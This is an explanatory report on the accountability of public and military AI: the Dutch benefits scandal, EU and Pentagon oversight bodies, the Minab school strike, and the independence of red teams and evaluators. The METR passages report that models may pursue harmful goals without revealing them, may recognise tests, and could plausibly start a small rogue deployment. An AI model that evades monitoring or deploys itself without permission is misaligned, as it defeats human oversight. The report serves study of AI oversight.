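The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, though this caused only part of the harm. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases gave childcare benefit applications a risk score. Amnesty International found in 2021 that officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of why they had scored highly. Whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen was one factor in the score. The country's data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

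Human decisions made the consequences severe. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected the families' childcare agency. Some parents would have faced this treatment even if the model had been accurate and unbiased.

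In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority, reviewed a case involving about 300 families and told managers in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that August. Managers did not follow Palmen's advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The 1956 warning about the Detroit reactor had also been easy to override while it was secret.

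Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws published their findings. The highest administrative court had backed the harsh repayment rule for years but changed its position in October 2019. A parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Some had lost their homes, and authorities had taken more than a thousand children of affected families into care.

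Under the US rules, a tool for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact by default. An agency could still argue that a model like the Dutch one, which only chose files that officials then read, is not the principal basis for any decision.

### A separate supervisor in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, polices how EU institutions use AI. It has long enforced privacy rules against these institutions, including the European Commission, and can now also fine them up to €1.5 million for a prohibited AI practice. Parliament and the member states appoint the supervisor for five years, and only the EU's highest court can remove the supervisor early. A different office, inside the Commission, polices companies' general-purpose models.

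This gives the supervisor much stronger protection than an American chief AI officer or inspector general has. The supervisor also has no duty to encourage AI, although it uses some AI tools itself. But its fines can only move money within the EU's budget, which is the weakness Konisky and Teodoro describe. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act also gave the EU until the end of 2030 to bring the existing AI in its large border and migration databases into compliance.

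The supervisor has changed a powerful institution's behaviour at least once. In March 2024 the supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and ordered the Commission to stop certain transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its contract and settings. In July 2025 the supervisor accepted that the Commission was now following the rules.

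The supervisor had less success with Europol, the EU's police agency. National police forces had sent Europol huge collections of data, including information about people with no established link to any crime. The supervisor began an inquiry in 2019 and reprimanded Europol in 2020. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to sort new data within six months and erase whatever it could not link to criminal activity. It gave Europol a year to do the same with the data it already held.

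Lawmakers changed the rules before that year was up. A regulation that took effect in June 2022 gave Europol 18 months to sort new data, or up to three years in some cases, and let it keep using much of the data it already held. The dispute was about stored data, but the regulation also matters for AI because it allows Europol to train and test algorithms on personal data.

A reasonable argument for the change is that large investigations can take years and elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how long police may keep data. The supervisor objected that lawmakers had retroactively legalized what it had just ordered Europol to stop, and it asked the EU's General Court to annul those parts of the regulation. In September 2023 the court found that the supervisor had no standing and dismissed the case without deciding who was right.

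This outcome is consistent with Wilson and Rachal's account. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost a series of disputes with regulators and courts over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress. A private company can also lobby to change the law, but a public agency can often argue that its work is the government's own.

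## How do armed forces test and investigate their own AI systems?

Armed forces are an extreme case of the problem Wilson and Rachal described, in which one part of government tries to control another. Much of their work is secret, and they can argue that delay gets soldiers killed. In 1983 the US Congress nevertheless gave the American military an unusually independent weapons tester. The Pentagon cut the tester's staff sharply in 2025. The military itself reviews whether a weapon is safe or lawful, and it conducts most investigations when an attack goes wrong.

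### The independent testing office

Before the 1980s, each US service ran the final tests of the weapons it wanted to buy. In these operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. Officers whose careers depended on a programme could choose easy conditions or explain away poor results. A presidential panel criticised this testing in 1970, but disputes over it continued. The Army, for instance, ordered the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun even though it had done badly in early trials.

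Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in September 1983, over the Pentagon's objections. The director must be a civilian. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for any dismissal. The director reports to the defence secretary without needing approval from the officials who develop and buy weapons, and sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time. The secretary may add comments to it.

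The services carry out the operational tests, but for a major programme the director must approve the test plan. Full production can't begin until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat. The director's office is strong on measuring risk and publishing findings, but it can't veto a purchase. A defence secretary can buy a weapon that failed its tests, although Congress will know about the failure.

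In 1985 John Krings, the first director of the Pentagon's operational testing office, found that the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did not protect troops effectively. His finding led the defence secretary to cancel it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

A later argument over the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, was about how to test it. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at fully loaded vehicles. By Burton's account, the Army had instead filled the Bradleys' fuel tanks with water, which could not catch fire. In 1986 Congress made realistic "live fire" tests compulsory, and the testing office later took over supervising them. A developer can similarly make a test of military AI too easy, for example by testing target-recognition software only in clear weather against uncamouflaged vehicles.

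### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results for Congress. The table gives the number of authorised civilian posts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
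| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

News reports in 2025 usually gave totals of 94 staff before the order and 46 after it. The first total included 82 civilians and 12 military staff, and the second included 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. These totals differ from GAO's because GAO left out military staff and counted authorised posts, some of which were presumably vacant. The press totals fell by about half, but the number of civilian posts fell by two-thirds before the office regained some of them.

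The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributed to several factors. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly six in June 2025, and was still almost four after the partial recovery.

The Pentagon justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that a smaller office would save more than $300 million a year. The argument has some merit, because the services have their own test organisations and a second layer of review takes time. GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

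Even so, GAO concluded that the cuts limit how much oversight the office can provide and how thorough it is. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now covered more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. These staff have an interest in saying their office needs more people, but they are also best placed to know which tests nobody is examining.

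They also worried that the services might avoid some operational and live-fire tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track for weapons that a service wants to prototype or field within five years. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

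Nobody has published figures on how the cuts affected AI testing. GAO's numbers divide the work by type of warfare, and an AI system could fall under any of them. There are reasons to expect AI testing to suffer more than average. The law requires the director to report on major programmes, but much military AI arrives as software or through smaller, faster projects that the office may leave off its list. AI also changes after its first test, so it needs repeated checks, and specialists who understand it are hard to replace.

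### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds. The drone would go through these steps:

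1. The Army works out whether the drone needs a senior review. If it decides against one, it must record that decision. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can give advice if the Army asks for it.
2. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second most senior officer) must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the drone will break off or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
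3. The Army develops and tests the drone. If the programme is on the testing office's list, the director must approve the plan for operational tests and judge whether the tests were rigorous enough.
4. Before troops use the drone, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They check the test results and the final legal review, and confirm that operators can switch the drone off and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
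5. The Army monitors the drone in use. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings can take it outside the original approval, and it then needs both reviews again.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require their publication, so its conditions are looser than those for civil agencies' waivers. But a law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report approvals and waivers to Congress.

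Many weapons don't need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive ones that an operator supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It doesn't apply at all to autonomous hacking tools or to software that is not itself a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticises the waiver as a loophole, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. The remark predates the current directive, but it suggests that in the policy's first seven years, either the military was not ready to build weapons that required the review or the exemptions covered nearly everything it built.

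Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one official to push a weapon through. But all the signatories work for the same defence secretary, and two of the under secretaries are responsible for developing and buying weapons. The testing director, who has the most independence, has only a representative on the working group. The standard is also flexible, because minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

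The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch the drone, without approving each tank it attacks. The text therefore doesn't require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive one "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

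### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the rules every year. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The memorandum requires rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties, but it also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give each new leadership a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

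Changing definitions could matter as much as changing the approval process. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warns that using "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably could lead to dangerous oversights when troops use the weapons. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software and people that finds, chooses and attacks a target as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a large gap, because software that recommends targets to an officer can currently stay outside the senior review, however much the officer relies on it.

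Congress may put some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would legally require the directive's review process and set up a central record of failures and near misses. According to Liang, the bill would also require the testing office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The office would struggle to do that with half its former civilian posts. The House version of the bill leaves more to the Pentagon.

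Michael Horowitz, who worked on the current directive as a Pentagon official, is fairly relaxed about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. The argument is good for weapons that miss or break down, because the troops who depend on them suffer. It is weaker for a weapon that reliably hits what its operator has wrongly identified as a target, since most of that harm falls on other people.

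### The AI office that builds and sets standards

The Pentagon created its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022 to spread the use of data and AI across the military. The office develops shared software and buys commercial models. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The chief AI officer, who both promotes and oversees AI, also helps set the standards by which others judge the office's products. Under Directive 3000.09, the officer issues guidance on testing the AI in autonomous weapons, evaluates that AI and advises the defence secretary about it. The office also works on the tools that testers use.

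A reorganisation in August 2025 concentrated these roles further by making the AI office, which promotes the use of AI, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. That official also has authority over some of the test standards, oversees the tests that engineers run during development and signs the first approval of a new autonomous weapon.

People who have built AI systems are likely to write better test standards than people who haven't, and a common set of tools saves each service from developing its own. But these developers may also write standards that their own projects can easily meet. The independent testing office sets its own standards for operational tests, and in December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office can therefore correct standards that are too lenient, but only for the programmes it has the staff to examine.

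Outside suppliers have lost some of their ability to act as a check. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Under the White House memorandum, agencies must now ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government can reasonably argue that a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during a war, but the rule also leaves the decision to stop a dangerous system with the institution using it.

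### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review their own new weapons. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

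Government lawyers usually ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at a military target instead of striking civilians indiscriminately. No international body checks their answers, and the protocol does not require states to publish them. Few states are known to have a formal procedure for these reviews.

A lawyer can judge a new bullet largely from its physical effects. The tank-hunting drone is harder to judge because its legality depends on how often it mistakes a bus or a tractor for a tank, which may differ between an open desert and a crowded town. The lawyer therefore depends on the engineers' tests. If those tests covered only the desert, the lawyer can't tell whether the drone would be lawful in the town, and might approve it only for deserts or demand more evidence. Retraining the software could change the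 error rate and make the original legal opinion out of date.

The US directive deals with part of this problem by requiring a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding. The early review helps because engineers can still change the design easily. But the lawyers work for the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders seldom see their reasoning. It is also unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" that needs an Article 36 review.

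### The United Kingdom

The UK has joined the protocol, so it is legally required to conduct these reviews. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank, carry them out. The ministry published a description of the process in 2016, but it does not publish individual reviews. The lawyers work outside the teams that buy weapons, but they are still serving officers in the ministry they advise.

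Britain has no close equivalent of the American testing director, who must by law send Congress independent findings about weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI instead require each part of defence to name a senior person responsible for using AI safely and ethically. That person is easy to hold responsible afterwards, but may be under pressure to get the system into service.

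The UK has a stronger internal regulator for accidents. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was badly flawed. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe, and a company hired as an independent adviser had not checked the work properly. The government then set up a separate Military Aviation Authority. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety in the armed forces, investigates serious accidents and often publishes its reports.

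This regulator belongs to the ministry but not to the units it inspects, much like the technical authority NASA created after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It could be a useful model for overseeing autonomous vehicles that might crash into people. But it deals mainly with accidents, so it would not usually examine whether an AI system had led an officer to attack the wrong building.

### The strike on a school in Minab

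On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The newspaper also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

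Public information about the cause comes from the press. NOTUS describes a mistaken American strike on a building that out-of-date data reportedly labelled as a military facility. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline goes further than the evidence, since the officials listed AI as one of several contributing causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it.

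The software is reportedly Maven, a Palantir system that helps officers find and choose targets, and which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to press reports, the military used these tools in about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages one every 86 seconds, although planners would have prepared many of the targets beforehand and different teams could check them at the same time.

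Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). Both companies have an interest in these answers, but the answers may be correct, because software can work as its makers intended and still recommend a school as a target if the database lists it as a barracks. If that happened, the more useful questions are whether anyone had tested the system with out-of-date records and whether the officers had enough time to check its suggestions.

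The senior review of autonomous weapons would probably not have covered either question. According to the available accounts, people chose the targets with the software's help, so Maven would not count as an autonomous weapon under the directive. The testing office could still examine such a system if it were on the oversight list.

The Pentagon is therefore investigating its own intelligence, its own staffing decisions and its own use of AI. Its leaders are responsible for some of the policies under examination. Hegseth told the military in January to become an "AI-first" force, and Erfan reports that the staff cuts affected an office that worked to protect civilians. President Trump also publicly blamed Iran for the strike long before the investigation was finished, which makes it more awkward for the people who work for him to reach a different conclusion.

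An earlier case, an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, suggests how such investigations can go. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. America's top military officer called it "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike, once The New York Times had published evidence that the driver of the targeted car was an aid worker. The Air Force's inspector general, who had no part in the strike, then blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The military established much of what had gone wrong, but by then outside reporting had made its first account impossible to defend.

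Some secrecy about Minab is justified, because a full report could reveal how the United States gathers intelligence and plans attacks. The Pentagon could still publish a redacted version or state which of the reported causes its investigators confirmed. It could also let Congress's auditors examine the full evidence. Until it does something like this, other users of similar software can't learn from the investigation.

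## Does a red team's independence change what it reports?

Armed forces rarely let outsiders test their AI. AI companies often do, but usually on terms the companies set. The best evidence that such terms matter comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India, who reported far more honestly when factories could no longer choose or pay them. Outside reviewers have corrected errors and exposed weak arguments in AI companies' work, but have mostly agreed with the developers that the risk was low.

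### Five questions about a red team

A red team's independence depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who chooses the testers? A developer that makes the choice can pass over the harshest ones.
2. Who pays them? Testers may go easy on a customer they want to keep.
3. What access and time do they get? Testers who have three days with a model may miss a serious problem.
4. Who can edit or block the report? The public can't act on a finding that the developer has removed.
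5. What happens to the testers after a bad report? They may lose a promotion, a contract or access to the next model.

The same questions apply to outside reviewers who check a developer's reasoning instead of attacking its model. The table gives typical answers for four kinds of team, although the terms vary between agreements.

| | In-house | Contracted | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
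| Who chooses | The developer | The developer | The developer invites them | The government, but the developer must agree to tests before release |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | Donors, though developers may supply free use of their models | Taxpayers |
| Access and time | The most | Set by contract | From a few days to several months | Set by agreement |
| Who controls publication | The developer | Usually the developer | The nonprofit, often subject to redactions | The government, within any confidentiality agreement |
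| Cost of a bad report | Promotion or job | The next contract | Future access | Future access or political support |

In-house teams have the best access but the least independence in every other respect.

Some evidence on payment comes from credit ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Who pays the reviewer may therefore matter less than how much the reviewer stands to lose.

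### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

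In practice, factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and factories that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 on average. Proper measurements usually cost more than that, so auditors must often have skipped some.

The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on all 473 eligible factories in two regions. They chose about half at random (3ie, which supported the study, gives the number as 233) and left the rest under the old system. The new system had four parts:

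1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same flat fee, which covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the rechecks showed them to be.

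The agency also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the board to receive accurate reports. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

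Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about factories in the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment and rechecks across the state, according to 3ie.

The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy brought further improvement in the second year, but the researchers did not test this by random assignment. An AI company that paid its reviewers a flat fee and still chose them itself could not expect the same results.

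Incentives should work better against deliberate cheating than against a bias that people don't notice. This may explain why the Gujarat findings differ from those of Moore and colleagues, whose agents were biased regardless of how they were paid. An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows the report is false. If AI evaluators are mostly biased without noticing it, reforms like Gujarat's would probably help them less.

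It would also be hard to recheck an AI evaluation in the same way. Two people can measure the smoke from one chimney and expect similar numbers, but AI risk has no agreed measuring instrument. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking test and compare the scores. However, those scores depend on how much time, computing power and outside help the model gets, and there is no accepted way to convert them into a probability of disaster. If a regulator paid evaluators for accuracy without a reliable reference value, it might only reward them for agreeing with one another.

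Random rechecks also deter cheating better when each auditor does many audits. Suppose each audit has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked. An auditor who files false reports on ten factories has an 11% chance of avoiding every recheck (0.8¹⁰), while a reviewer who misjudges three AI models a year has a 51% chance. An AI regulator would therefore have to recheck most models, or recheck a sample of the individual tests within each review.

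### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly asked METR to review its risk reports, so researchers can follow one developer and one outside reviewer over a year.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents and answers from staff | Risk very low, with some weak arguments |
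| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other internal material | Risk very low but not negligible, with doubts about the behaviour tests |
| May 2026 | AI that automates research | Non-public material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misaligned behaviour | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
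| November 2026 | AI that automates research | Extensive internal data during an 11-week assessment | Risk low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the most detailed account of how a review changed a developer's report. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the amount of this training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

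METR's draft review listed 17 minor problems and 6 significant ones, while the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic fixed many of the original problems, and a few on the final list were new. METR still thought Opus 4 might pursue harmful goals without writing about them, and that Anthropic's monitoring and tests could then miss them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised the company's behaviour tests as tests. Neither problem changed METR's view that the overall risk was very low, partly because the model was not very capable.

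The access had gaps. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no major inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train the models.

In the review of Opus 4.6, METR objected that Anthropic's behaviour tests had missed some minor misconduct and so might have missed other problems. METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's use of this evidence was reasonable, but the evidence was available only because the review came out after the release.

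METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

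By October, METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk but not on the main reason for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. A low estimate that rests on limited abilities is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the next model will probably be more capable.

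METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews, but the details suggest that it was willing to criticise Anthropic and that its reviews were useful. METR found a factual error, prompted a correction about training and explained why some of Anthropic's arguments could fail for stronger models. However, it has never told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to release, so nobody knows how either organisation would handle that disagreement.

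### More access can mean more redactions

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

For its November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

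According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing material in general terms. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

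Anthropic's legal rights were a poor guide to how much it would remove. It could have vetoed the entire October review but removed nothing from it. It removed much more in November because METR had seen far more information that a competitor could use. Redactions to an earlier review of OpenAI's GPT-5 fit the same pattern. According to Sato, a METR staff member, they covered details such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning and did not affect the conclusions.

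METR's deep access still gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's own public report. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its main estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one measure, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

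A number just below a threshold should attract attention, as the readings in Gujarat did. The comparison is limited, since Anthropic gave METR the underlying figures and nothing suggests Anthropic falsified them. But the public wording made the result look further from the threshold than it was. In its separate review of the risk report, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

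Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could investigate. The two had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders can't measure this division themselves, and OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team had complained about how OpenAI divided its own computing power.

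Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Although METR could survive without Anthropic, this team needs Anthropic's tools to do its work. Some operational dependence seems unavoidable if evaluators are to see what employees see.

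### The pilot with four companies

In a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026, METR examined whether each company's agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited reasoning and see private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

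METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *June 2026 progress report* adds that deeper access let the organisation state a limit on the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. The pilot also covered models the companies were using only internally, which a review tied to a public release could easily miss.

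The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. In earlier projects, companies could often review and approve METR's text, so METR was more independent this time.

METR made other concessions to get the companies to take part. Any company could drop out silently before approving the use of its private information. A company with embarrassing results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. This creates the same problem as reporting only the best of several tests. The four companies that took part could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR disclosed these redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

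METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editorial caution, but METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these decisions. Comparisons would have been very useful to customers and regulators. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since few internal safety teams publish an account of what they chose to leave out.

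In 2026 METR also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

### Comparing developers' results with outsiders' results

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards turned off, and both published their results that August. A competitor has the opposite conflict of interest from a developer, because it gains if the model looks bad.

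Neither company judged the other's models especially harshly. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on one test of factual accuracy, which helped them avoid mistakes but made them less useful. It also found that Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

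Competitors have the skill and computing power that many outside testers lack. But each company knew that the other would publish too, which gave both a reason to be polite. They tested models that were already on sale, so neither could have influenced the decision to release them. Each also used tests developed for its own models, and these might not work as well on another company's.

Developers' reports and outside evaluations also cover different subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports developers published at release with 183 later evaluations. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, while developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had become sparser. But only the developers could reliably report matters such as where their training data came from. The study measured what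 each group reported, so it doesn't show whose results were more accurate.

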